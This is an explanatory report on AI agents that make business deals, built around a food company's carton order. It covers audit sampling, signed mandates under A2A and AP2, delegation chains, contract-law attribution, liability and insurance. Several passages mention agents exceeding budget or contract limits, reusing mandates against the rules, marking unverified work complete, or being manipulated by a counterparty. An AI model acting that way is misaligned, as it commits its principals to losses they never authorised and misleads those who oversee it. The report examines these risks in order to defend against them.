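This assumes that the auditor recognises every bad deal. If the auditor recognises only 60% of them, each bad deal has a 3% chance of being found, and the firm's chance of finding at least one falls to 46%.

| Deals examined in a month | Chance of finding at least one of 20 bad deals | The same, if the auditor recognises 60% of bad deals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (5%) | 64% | 46% |
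| 200 (10%) | 88% | 71% |
| 400 (20%) | 99% | 92% |

A firm can avoid some of this work if it can wait longer to find a problem. If its agents keep making 20 bad deals a month, auditing 5% of deals for three months gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming the auditor recognises every bad deal in the sample. One may be enough if many of the bad deals have the same cause. For example, an auditor who finds that an agent revealed its price limit to one supplier can search the other logs for the same mistake.

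Rarer problems take longer to find. The monitor in the example missed four bad deals a month, and a 5% audit has only a 19% chance of including any of them. The audit also gives at best a rough estimate of how common bad deals are. If the auditor finds one bad deal in a sample of 100, the true rate could be well under 1% or as high as 5%.

The firm should examine every unusually large deal as well as the random sample, because a single disastrous deal has only a 5% chance of being in that sample. But an audit comes after the agreement. If an agent commits the food company to €2 million of cartons it can't use, the auditor may find the mistake the next morning, when the supplier already has its contract. To prevent the loss, the company needs a limit in code or a person's approval before the agent agrees.

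## How can one firm know whom the other's agent speaks for and what it may agree to?

Firms can already check who published the details of another firm's agent, and whether someone approved a purchase within stated limits. Authority that has passed through several agents is much harder to check, because no widely used standard covers this yet. No technical check can show that a principal wanted what they approved.

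When the food company's buying agent contacts the carton supplier, the supplier needs to know which agent it is, which firm it acts for, and what it may commit that firm to. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give a similar list of what an outsider should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person permitted what the agent is doing.

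The supplier can answer one of these questions correctly and still be wrong about the others. It might know for certain that the agent belongs to the food company, but not that the company set it up only to compare prices and not to order anything. Or an impostor's agent might show a genuine mandate copied from the food company's agent. South and colleagues describe a hospital's agent that submits claims to an insurer's agent. If the two agents can't verify each other, a fraudster could submit false claims in the hospital's name, or the insurer could reject valid claims because it suspects fraud.

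### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. The signer keeps one, the private key, secret and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who wants it. Software uses the private key to produce a signature for a particular document, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature and document match. If someone changes a price from €0.41 to €0.42 after the document is signed, the check fails.

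A valid signature therefore shows that whoever held the private key signed exactly this text. The supplier still needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to the food company. For example, the company might publish the public key on its own website, or a bank might vouch for it. The signature also doesn't show that the text is true, or that the signer read it.

A verifiable credential is a signed statement that its holder can show to others, much like a driving licence. The food company could give its buying agent a credential stating that the agent may order cartons until Friday, and the supplier could check it without phoning the food company. The credential can include the agent's public key. The supplier then asks the agent to sign a new message, which requires the matching private key, so a stolen copy of the credential is useless on its own.

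Some credentials also allow selective disclosure, which lets the holder hide some fields without invalidating the signature. This is useful in bargaining, because a mandate usually contains a price limit that the firm wants to keep from the other side.

### What Agent2Agent settles

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for how agents find each other and exchange messages. Google launched it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026. Kelly (2026) reports in *A2A Joins AAIF* that the standard moved to that foundation in August. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* counts more than 150 organisations that support A2A, but this figure doesn't show how many use it to make deals with other firms.

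A firm that offers an agent to outsiders puts its agent card at a standard web address, as specification.website's *A2A agent cards* explains. The buying agent can read the supplier's card to learn what the selling agent does and how to contact it. Version 1.0 of A2A added signed cards, so the buying agent can also check who signed the card and whether anyone has altered it since.

The supplier may learn less about the buying agent, because cards describe agents that others can call on, and an agent that only places orders needn't have one. Lin (2026) also stresses in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* that a card doesn't establish what an agent is authorised to do. The firm that runs the system still has to check the caller's credentials and decide which cards to trust.

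A2A carries messages but does not define what an agent may commit its firm to. *AAP*, a July 2026 discussion draft that is not an adopted standard, proposes a separate layer of limited, short-lived permissions to fill this gap. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, identified other gaps in February 2026, shortly before A2A version 1.0: agents had no structured way to settle scope, cost and liability before starting work, and an agent could mark a task as complete without anyone verifying it.

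### What the Agent Payments Protocol settles

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds the signed mandates that A2A lacks. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards. The latest release is version 0.2, from April 2026, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*. AP2 was designed for shoppers, so firms would have to adapt it.

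AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate goes to the seller and covers what the agent may buy. A payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the payment and covers how much the agent may pay and by what means. Each kind has an open form, which sets limits before the agent has found anything to buy, and a closed form, which approves one specific purchase.

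If a person is present, she gives prior approval by signing the closed mandates herself after seeing the final order. If she will be away, she signs open mandates in advance that set her limits. The agent later signs closed mandates for a purchase within those limits, and the seller receives both her signature and the agent's.

The specification treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code must perform all the checks, and the screen where a person approves a mandate must not rely on an AI model. A seller might still persuade the agent to choose the wrong item, but the order would fail the check if the mandate listed the right one.

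But the mandate itself could be wrong. The shopping agent drafts it after working out what the person wants, and AP2 doesn't cover how the agent does that. Suppose the purchasing manager asks for "the usual cartons" and the agent enters the item number of last year's size. If she signs without noticing, every later check will succeed, because the signature is genuine, the item is on the list and the price is within budget. AP2's documentation uses the term "verifiable intent", but the supplier can verify only what she approved. The experiments on permission prompts suggest that people approve a lot without reading it closely.

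AP2 also lacks some features that firms would need. It does not currently cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another or the procedure for resolving disputes. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that the initial version supports payments such as cards, with bank transfers to follow, but many firms pay suppliers by transfer after receiving an invoice. Experience with AP2 is also limited. Lumar's *AP2*, a software vendor's guide, put adoption at "early pilots" in July 2026.

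### The carton mandate, from issue to revocation

The food company could adapt these methods for its order of 50,000 cartons. The purchasing manager would first issue the mandate, with its limits on price, delivery and length of commitment. AP2's checkout mandate has built-in limits only on which sellers the agent may use and which items it may buy. Firms can define other limits, but each needs a rule that software can apply. To require delivery within 30 days, for example, the food company and supplier would have to agree whether the 30 days start on the date of the order or the date of the mandate.

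The manager then signs the mandate, which includes the buying agent's public key and an expiry date. AP2 recommends setting that date as early as the task allows. Unlike a shopper spending her own money, an employee has a spending limit, and the supplier can't learn the manager's limit from the company's signature. The finance department could issue her a separate credential stating that she may sign for up to €25,000. AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign instead of the user, in which case the supplier has to trust that the provider obtained the manager's approval.

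Next, the buying agent presents the mandate. If it shows the supplier all of it before bargaining, it reveals its limit of €0.42 a carton. With selective disclosure, the agent could show only that it may order cartons from this supplier until Friday. AP2 offers some protection by sending the budget to the payment companies instead of the seller. But one company can fill several of these roles, so a supplier that processes its own payments might see the budget. By then the firms would have agreed on the price of this order, but the supplier could use it in the next negotiation.

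Suppose the agents settle on €0.41, with delivery in 28 days. The supplier's system signs a document stating these terms. The buying agent then signs a closed mandate containing a fingerprint of that document, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a term. The supplier's software checks the signatures, the fingerprint, and whether the order meets the limits it has access to.

Sometimes the software can't tell whether an order meets a limit, perhaps because the supplier has only a slightly thicker carton in stock. Under AP2, the supplier can then return an error that brings the manager back to approve the final order herself. It is useful that a counterparty can trigger escalation too, because it may notice a problem that the buying agent has missed.

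The supplier can't easily tell whether the agent has used the same mandate with another supplier. AP2 forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless the first seller rejected it, but an agent that has gone wrong may not follow that rule. The company that handles the payments is better placed to catch the reuse, since it would see both payments. If the food company has 30 days to pay, though, the second payment might not appear until long after both suppliers have started production.

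If the supplier finds no problems, it accepts and returns a signed receipt. Both firms then have a record of what the manager approved and what the agents agreed, and an auditor can verify that the documents belong together. The record doesn't show why the buying agent accepted €0.41, so the food company still needs its decision log. Whether an order above the limit would bind the food company is a separate, legal question.

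The manager may also want to revoke the mandate. If she cancels the purchase on Wednesday but the mandate runs until Friday, the supplier's check would still succeed because her signature remains valid. The food company could publish a list of cancelled mandates for suppliers to check just before accepting an order. Or it could issue one-day mandates and renew them each morning, so that a cancelled mandate would expire within 24 hours. Daily renewal would also have helped the firm in Reid and colleagues' example, which halved its agent's spending limit during several days of talks.

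### When the buying agent hires a freight agent

Suppose the supplier will have the cartons ready on time, but the food company has to collect them. The buying agent would need to engage a logistics company's freight agent and let it spend up to €1,500. The carton mandate alone wouldn't allow this, because the cartons cost €20,500 of the permitted €21,000. Only €500 is left, and an agent can't pass on authority it doesn't have. The purchasing manager would have to approve a separate transport budget of €1,500.

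The buying agent should then give the freight agent permission only to book transport for this order. If it handed over its whole mandate, an error or a hacker in the logistics company's system could put €21,000 at risk instead of €1,500. The freight agent also doesn't need to know what the cartons cost.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* applies this rule at every step of a delegation chain. One method it suggests is a digital permission to which each holder can add restrictions. If the freight agent hires a haulier, for example, it could limit the permission to one route and one day. The haulier would then have less authority than the freight agent, which in turn has less than the buying agent.

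Narrowing each agent's permission doesn't limit the total that the agents can commit the firm to spend. If the buying agent gives three freight agents €1,500 each so that they compete for the job, all three might book a lorry, and the food company would owe up to €4,500 although every agent stayed within its limit. The buying agent could instead let all three make offers but authorise only one to book.

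Firms at the far end of a chain of agents have trouble checking where the instructions they receive came from. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, traces part of the problem to OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give an app access to their calendar, for example. It was designed for one app dealing with one service, with a person present to consent. When firms use it unchanged for agents, the agents often use the person's own access or a permanent password with very broad rights. A log may then show that the purchasing manager booked a lorry when another company's agent did. The survey finds no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace authority back to the original person.

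Even when the permissions are correct, there may be no one to hold responsible for a mistake. Suppose the manager specifies a clean, dry lorry because the cartons will hold food. The buying agent passes on the weight, address and date, but not this requirement. The freight agent chooses the cheapest haulier, which loads the cartons beside leaking drums of solvent. No agent has exceeded its authority, but the food company has no contract with the haulier, and the haulier never received the instruction.

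Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero propose that everyone in the chain answer for the whole task they accepted, including the parts they pass on. If the haulier made the mistake, the food company would claim against the logistics company, which would claim against the haulier. In this case, the instruction was lost before it reached the logistics company, so the food company might have nobody to claim against. A signed record of what each agent passed on would at least show where the mistake happened.

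For long chains, the researchers suggest "liability firebreaks". At a point the parties agreed in advance, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. The freight agent might be free to hire one haulier but have to stop if that haulier wanted to pass the job to another. Stopping would take time, and a logistics company would probably charge for accepting the liability.

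### The rest of the framework, and its evidence

These rules are part of a larger framework that covers the whole process of delegation, starting before an agent hands over a task. It would apply to the freight job roughly as follows.

| Part | What the framework proposes | What it might mean for the freight job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment | Check the other agent's skills, capacity and record, and how serious and reversible a failure would be | The buying agent asks whether the logistics company carries food packaging and has a lorry free that week |
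| Specification | Agree beforehand what will prove that the work is complete, and split up tasks that are hard to verify | Both sides agree on a signed delivery note, a carton count and photographs of the load |
| Monitoring | Follow the work directly, or get signed reports from the agent in between | The freight agent reports the collection and confirms that it checked the haulier |
| Accountability | Hold payment until someone has verified the work, and make each party answer for those it engages | The logistics company is paid after delivery and answers for the haulier's mistakes |

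Specification is probably the most useful part for a purchasing manager. "Find good transport" is hard to verify, but she could ask for delivery by a certain hour, a lorry certified for food packaging, and a price no higher than the lowest of three quotes. Each is fairly easy to check, and the last makes a mediocre price easier to notice.

An agent's record can mislead. The researchers note that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy jobs, so 500 faultless deliveries of office paper would be weak evidence that it can handle food packaging. They suggest signed references for particular skills instead of a single score. Monitoring is also limited in a chain, because the food company may have no right to inspect the haulier. It then has to rely on the logistics company's reports, and the researchers suggest having a trusted outsider certify that company's monitoring methods.

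These checks cost money. The researchers worry that thorough checks could become a luxury and that agents competing on price would skip them, so they want mandatory minimum checks for certain tasks, such as financial transactions.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* is a proposal, with no experiments or working system showing that its parts would work together. It relies on research into how human organisations delegate and on existing work in computer science. *AESP* (2026), which proposes a payment protocol for agents, calls *Intelligent AI Delegation* a conceptual treatment that leaves implementation open. Some of the tools also work poorly for physical goods. A cryptographic proof can show that a program ran correctly, but someone still has to check whether the cartons are wet.

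### Standards still in progress

South and colleagues make a narrower, more concrete proposal, which extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a related sign-in standard. A user would sign a delegation credential that identifies both the user and the agent and lists what the agent may do, so that any service could check it. The researchers also outline a way to turn permissions written in ordinary language into precise access rules, though someone would still have to check that the rules match what the user meant.

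The credential could also list what the agent can't do. In one of their examples, a doctor uses a text-only agent in a medical portal that treats it as able to handle everything in the patient's file. The agent can't process a specialist's video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it didn't use all the information. If the credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video. Likewise, a carton supplier could send its technical drawings to the purchasing manager if the buying agent's credential showed that it couldn't read them.

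Their paper dates from January 2025, and *AI Identity* still found the problem of longer delegation chains unsolved in April 2026. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) describes another way to record these chains, but it is one author's proposal, despite the version number.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), published the same month, consists largely of questions. NIST asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. It also asks how to identify agents "in an enterprise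 architecture", meaning within an organisation's own systems. Even with good answers to that question, firms would still have to agree on how to recognise one another's agents.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that comments closed on 2 April and that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. It announces a talk on the agency's next steps for 10 November 2026, so a standard probably won't be finished soon.

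### Can a firm refuse to deal with agents?

A supplier that can't verify an agent may prefer not to deal with it. The best-known legal dispute over this involves an agent that acts for consumers. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of accessing the accounts covertly and ignoring requests to stop. A federal judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site in March 2026.

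On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that ban. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the ruling as the first by such a court on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms. Amazon had relied on a law against accessing computers without permission. The court found that the user was accessing the site, because Comet needs a user's direction to shop there, and that Perplexity itself probably wasn't breaking the law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

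In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the court decided only whether to keep a temporary ban on Perplexity's shopping agent, and mainly on the basis of computer-access laws. The case continues in the lower court, as Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in taking the ruling to mean that no statute lets retailers and publishers bar agents. The reported reasoning does not oblige a seller to accept an agent's order.

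Suppliers that sell to firms usually have more control than an online shop. They can choose their customers, and a standing contract can require that a person place every order or that agents carry signed mandates. But a supplier can enforce either term only if it can recognise an agent. Amazon claims that Perplexity disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, and a buyer whose supplier bans agents might be tempted to do the same. The carton supplier could instead ask a person to confirm the first order and accept signed mandates for repeat orders, which would give the food company less reason to hide its agent.

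## Who is bound by a deal an agent makes, and who bears the loss if it was a mistake?

A firm will usually be bound by the deals its agent makes, even when the agent broke a limit that the other side couldn't see. The firm may escape a deal if the other side knew, or should have known, that something had gone wrong. Otherwise the firm bears the loss first and often can't pass it on, because software contracts limit what providers pay and ordinary business insurance seldom covers a bad bargain. Courts have decided few cases on how this law applies to AI agents that bargain with each other, so predictions about particular deals are uncertain.

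### Why the firm answers for its software

A legal agent, such as an employee or a broker, owes duties to the principal and may have to compensate a counterparty for claiming authority they didn't have. Software can't owe duties or own money to pay compensation. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

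Statutes reach a similar result through attribution, which treats the software's actions as those of a person or firm. The main US example is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA calls such software an "electronic agent", but that doesn't make it an agent in law. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, which enacts part of UETA, two firms' programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms.

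Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The official commentary gives an example close to the carton order, in which a firm programs its computer to order goods when stock reaches a certain level. The order counts as the firm's own. That computer follows fixed rules, unlike an AI agent, so the example doesn't settle every case. But the drafters wanted courts to apply the Act to unforeseen technologies.

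The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) dealt with AI more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding who is treated as having taken an automated system's action, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the law attributes the action to whoever used the system to take it.

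The user doesn't have to own the system to be bound by its deals. If the food company rents its buying agent from a provider, a court would consider who deployed the agent, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the deal. In this case, the food company did all three. It doesn't matter that the purchasing manager didn't know about each message, and the company can't deny that the act was its own merely because the result was unexpected. The drafters chose the word "action" over "decision" to avoid implying that software has a will of its own.

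Attribution only identifies the firm behind an act. A court could attribute an offer to the food company and still let the company out of the contract because of a mistake.

A model law also has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL's table of countries that have adopted its texts, dated 1 September 2026, has no column for this one (UNCITRAL, 2026), though that doesn't prove that no country has enacted it. The enactments that UNCITRAL (2026) lists for 2025 all concern its other model laws. The Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade offers another route. It covers automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal, and Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* explains that it is meant to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts.

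### Can software have authority?

If a human buyer had ordered the cartons, a court would ask what authority the buyer had. Actual authority is what the principal has allowed, expressly or by implication. Apparent authority is what the counterparty reasonably believes the principal has allowed, because of something the principal said or did. A firm that calls someone its head of purchasing may have to honour a contract it privately told them not to sign. But buyers can't give themselves apparent authority just by claiming to have it.

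Lawyers disagree about whether these ideas fit software. Some see an agent as only a tool, so whatever it sends is the firm's own message, as if the manager had typed it. The tool has no authority of its own to exceed, and a private limit matters only if the counterparty had reason to suspect a mistake. Others think an agent that chooses terms is enough like an employee for courts to apply the test of apparent authority, even though the software isn't legally an agent.

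A more basic objection to attributing the deal to the firm is that this may stretch the user's intention too far when an AI sets the terms by its own judgement. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* raises this question and quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions don't show enough intent to support a contractual promise.

Contract law mostly judges intention by outward conduct, which answers part of this objection. A firm that sends an agent to order cartons shows that it intends to honour orders of roughly that kind. Scholz's point is more persuasive for unusual terms, since the instruction "get us some cartons" hardly shows an intention to sign an exclusive three-year contract.

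The tool view and the authority view often lead to the same result, because both depend on what the counterparty could see. They differ when the supplier had reason to doubt the agent's authority but no reason to suspect a mistake. The food company might then escape the deal under the authority view but not the tool view. UNCITRAL doesn't choose between them and leaves each country's law of agency in place.

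### Mistakes when nobody is watching

Courts have long refused to let people enforce a deal when they knew the offer was a mistake. In the English case of *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound when he meant the same price per piece. The buyer couldn't enforce the deal because the parties had always discussed prices per piece, so he must have realised the mistake. If he had had no reason to notice it, the seller would probably have had to deliver.

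UETA's section on errors gives firms little extra protection. The West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error* lets an individual undo an error they make while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. This protects a person who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a website, but not a firm whose own agent makes the error.

The same section does cover errors in transmission. Suppose the two firms have agreed that their systems will read every price back, and an order sent at €0.42 a carton arrives at €0.62. If the supplier skipped the check that would have caught this, the food company can avoid the effect of the error. But if the buying agent wrote €0.62, nothing went wrong in transmission, and the company has to rely on the general law of mistake.

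The main issue in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) was how that law works between two programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. In April 2017, a fault cut off the exchange's supply of outside prices. The platform then began to close the positions of some traders who had borrowed to invest, and bought ether for them from B2C2 at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market price. B2C2's programmer had set that price as a fallback for when the market held too few orders. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades.

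RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* describes B2C2's gain as a windfall from a catastrophic error in the platform's logic. The court still found that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing completed trades.

Quoine argued that the other traders were mistaken and that B2C2 knew it. But the trades happened automatically, so the court considered what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that the court asked whether he knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. He had set the price to protect B2C2, not to take advantage of a mistake, so the trades stood.

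Four of the five judges formed the majority, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). Lord Mance dissented because the price was so absurd that any honest trader who saw it would have realised something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test suits deterministic programs like B2C2's, because anyone could find the fallback price in the code. An AI selling agent has no line of code that determines what it will do when a buyer offers €0.62. Its manager may have written only "get the best price", and the engineers who built the model know nothing about these cartons. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to judge a firm's state of mind in such cases, but left the matter to the courts.

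Applied to agents, the test could also discourage oversight. If a supplier's employee watches the talks live and sees an absurd price, the supplier may know of the mistake before the deal closes, whereas it could more easily deny knowing if it had let its agent run unwatched.

The Model Law's optional article 8 reduces that advantage, because it also considers what the counterparty should have known. A counterparty can't rely on an automated act if the firm behind it could not reasonably have expected the act and the counterparty knew or should have known that the firm didn't expect it. Article 8 is an exception to UNCITRAL's principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated systems do. It covers AI systems that work as designed but do something surprising, as well as programming errors and outside interference.

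### The agent pays €0.62 a carton

Suppose the food company's buying agent may pay at most €0.42 a carton but agrees to pay €0.62. The order for 50,000 cartons then costs €31,000, which is €10,000 more than the agent was allowed to spend. Whether the company has to pay depends a lot on how the agents reached that price.

If the supplier asked for €0.46 and the buying agent replied that it would pay €0.62, something is obviously wrong, because buyers don't offer a third more than the asking price. The hare-skin case would probably help the food company, and so would article 8 in countries that have enacted it.

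The result under the Singapore test is less certain if only the selling agent saw the message. A manager who told the agent to accept anything above €0.37 wasn't planning to exploit errors. The food company would have a much better case if the manager had told the agent to look for confused buyers and hold them to what they offered.

Now suppose cartons are scarce. The supplier opens at €0.68 and the agents haggle down to €0.62. The supplier sees a customer paying the going rate and has no reason to suspect a mistake. The food company is probably bound, even though its agent broke a clear limit.

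A signed mandate could change this. If the supplier had seen the limit of €0.42, it couldn't reasonably have believed that the agent was free to pay €0.62. But a firm that hides its limit to bargain better gives up the chance to rely on it. One compromise is to show the supplier a higher outer limit. A mandate that caps the order at €25,000, or €0.50 a carton, would reveal little about the price the company hopes to pay, but would show that the agent had no authority to agree to €31,000.

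Article 8 also requires that the company could not reasonably have expected the overpayment, which may become harder to argue. Researchers have already published tests in which agents exceeded their budgets, and a few lines of ordinary code would have blocked this order. A court might think that a firm that left out this code should have expected the overpayment.

### The agent accepts a three-year exclusive contract

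Suppose instead that the agent gets a good price, €0.41 a carton, but agrees to buy all the company's cartons from this supplier for three years, when its mandate allows only 12 months. If the company uses 600,000 cartons a year and a rival offers €0.38 after the first year, the other two years will cost the company an extra €36,000. It will also have no second supplier if this one's factory burns down.

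The law of mistake would probably offer the company little help, because the deal doesn't look like a slip. Suppliers often ask for long exclusive contracts, and some buyers accept them in return for a lower price. The company has a better argument that the agent lacked authority, because in many firms a buyer can place an order but a director has to sign a commitment like this one.

What the supplier knew about the food company matters. If a director signed the last two supply contracts, the supplier has reason to wonder whether an agent is allowed to sign the next one. The supplier could check by emailing the purchasing manager, and a day's wait is trivial for a three-year contract. But if the company's published agent card describes the agent as able to conclude supply contracts, or if the agent signed a similar contract last year and the company honoured it, the supplier could reasonably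 believe the agent had authority.

The food company would also have to act quickly, because a company that learns of an unauthorised contract and keeps taking the benefits may ratify it, which means adopting the contract after the fact. An inflated price appears on the first invoice, but an exclusivity clause may go unnoticed until someone tries to buy elsewhere, and auditors who check only prices would miss it.

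| What the supplier could see | €0.62 a carton | Three-year exclusive contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A mandate showing the limit that the agent broke | Company probably not bound | Company probably not bound |
| Only that the agent may order cartons | Probably bound if the price is near the market | Uncertain, and may depend on whether courts apply the test of authority |
| A sharp break from earlier offers or dealings | Probably not bound | Uncertain, but the supplier had reason to ask |
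| The company's own statement that the agent may conclude supply contracts | Probably bound unless the price is absurd | Probably bound |

### Agreeing on the answer beforehand

Firms that trade regularly can settle much of this themselves. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers terms that two firms can add to a framework contract, or that a marketplace can add to its rules. The terms come from a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the institute has not approved.

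The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome": an act outside the purposes or parameters in the contract, an act the parties couldn't reasonably expect, or an act that departs from the settings the user chose in accordance with the contract. The definition based on the contract is the safest for the carton supplier, because both firms can read the contract. The one based on settings could let the food company rely on a limit the supplier never saw, unless the contract states it too.

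The parties then choose what happens after an unexpected outcome.

| Option | Effect on the firm whose agent acted | Likely problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | It is not bound | The supplier may find out after it has made the cartons |
| B | It can object promptly, and both firms review the act | The supplier can simply refuse to cancel |
| C | It is not bound and must give prompt notice, but may choose to accept the deal | It can keep lucky surprises and reject unlucky ones, and the draft doesn't state what happens if it gives no notice |
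| D | It is not bound if it gives prompt notice, and is bound otherwise | It may lose its protection before anyone checks the deal |

Option D looks best for the cartons. It gives the food company a reason to audit its deals quickly and lets the supplier know when it can start production. The firms should replace "promptly" with a fixed deadline, such as one working day, or they will argue about what "promptly" means.

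The draft also lets firms list the agents they may use. Under one version, a firm that uses an unlisted agent is bound by everything the agent does and must compensate the other side for any losses. That could deter a buyer from trying out a cheap new agent on a real supplier. But none of these terms helps when an agent meets a supplier for the first time on the open internet.

### Who ends up paying?

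If the food company has to honour the order at €0.62, it pays €10,500 more than it would have at €0.41, and it will look for someone to share that loss. An article on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, describes how the principal, the seller, the AI platform and the payment firm can each plausibly argue that someone else should pay.

The article calls the hardest cases "misauthorized". In these cases, the principal did delegate something, the agent was genuine and the seller relied on it in good faith, but the result still wasn't what the principal thought it had allowed. Nickerson (2026), in *Five Questions In-house Counsel Should Ask About Agentic Commerce*, similarly separates unauthorised transactions, such as fraud, from ones that the user didn't intend but that were reasonable given the instructions. She mostly discusses shoppers, whom consumer law protects, whereas a business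 depends more on its contracts.

If the agent ignored a limit, the provider is the obvious party to claim against. But standard terms for business software often guarantee little about the quality of the output, exclude lost profits and cap liability at a year's fees. If the company pays €6,000 a year for the agent, such a cap would leave €4,500 of its €10,500 loss uncovered, even if it proved a breach.

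Some countries control these terms in contracts between businesses. English courts, for example, can refuse to apply an unreasonable exclusion in a firm's standard terms, and German courts also review standard terms. Negotiating a narrow promise at the start would be cheaper than challenging the terms in court. A sensible provider won't guarantee good bargains, but it might agree to pay if its software lets through an order above a limit set in code. The provider can test for that failure, and the customer can easily prove it.

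The company might also sue for negligence, which requires a duty to take care, a failure to do so and a resulting loss. English and US courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses this way, such as paying too much for cartons, especially when the parties could have dealt with the risk by contract.

A negligence claim is more promising when an agent makes a false statement. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a consumer case in British Columbia, an airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. A supplier whose selling agent wrongly says that a coating is safe for food could expect a similar ruling.

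Product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness, but it rarely covers this sort of loss between firms. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but only natural persons can claim under it, and it excludes damage to property used solely for professional purposes. US courts generally follow the economic loss rule, which leaves purely financial losses from a defective product to contract law. If the cartons contaminated the food and someone fell ill, that person would have much more protection under both systems.

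A marketplace may have rules that let it cancel obvious errors, and the Model Law leaves such rules in force. Quoine's defeat shows that a platform risks losing in court if it reverses deals without a clear right to do so. Payment firms have even less reason to judge a deal, since their job is to carry out valid instructions. They may be liable for a payment if a thief used the agent's credentials and their own security checks failed. The company pays for the cartons on invoice, so the dispute may start before any payment firm is involved.

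### What insurance covers

Most business insurance covers other kinds of loss. General liability policies mainly cover injury to other people and damage to their property. Cyber policies cover break-ins and outages, crime policies cover theft and fraud, and professional liability policies cover clients' claims about bad work. The loss when an agent pays €0.62 a carton by innocent mistake doesn't fit any of these well. Many policies also don't mention AI, so insurers and firms could dispute whether they cover such a loss.

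Some insurers are removing doubt about coverage by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These exclusions matter more when an agent's wrong advice leads to an injury than when an agent places an overpriced order, which such policies would seldom have covered anyway.

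Other insurers now cover losses from AI tools that perform badly. A company called Armilla began selling such cover in 2025, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The food company should check whether such a policy pays for its own losses or only for claims by others, and what it requires of the company's staff. If the policy assumes that a person approves every order above €20,000, and nobody does, the insurer may refuse to pay.

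### What California's AB 316 rules out

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm the plaintiff alleges.

It doesn't make either of them automatically liable. The claimant still has to prove the case, and the defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault. If a selling agent invents a safety certificate, the supplier can't blame the agent's independence, but it might still argue that the food company should have tested the cartons.

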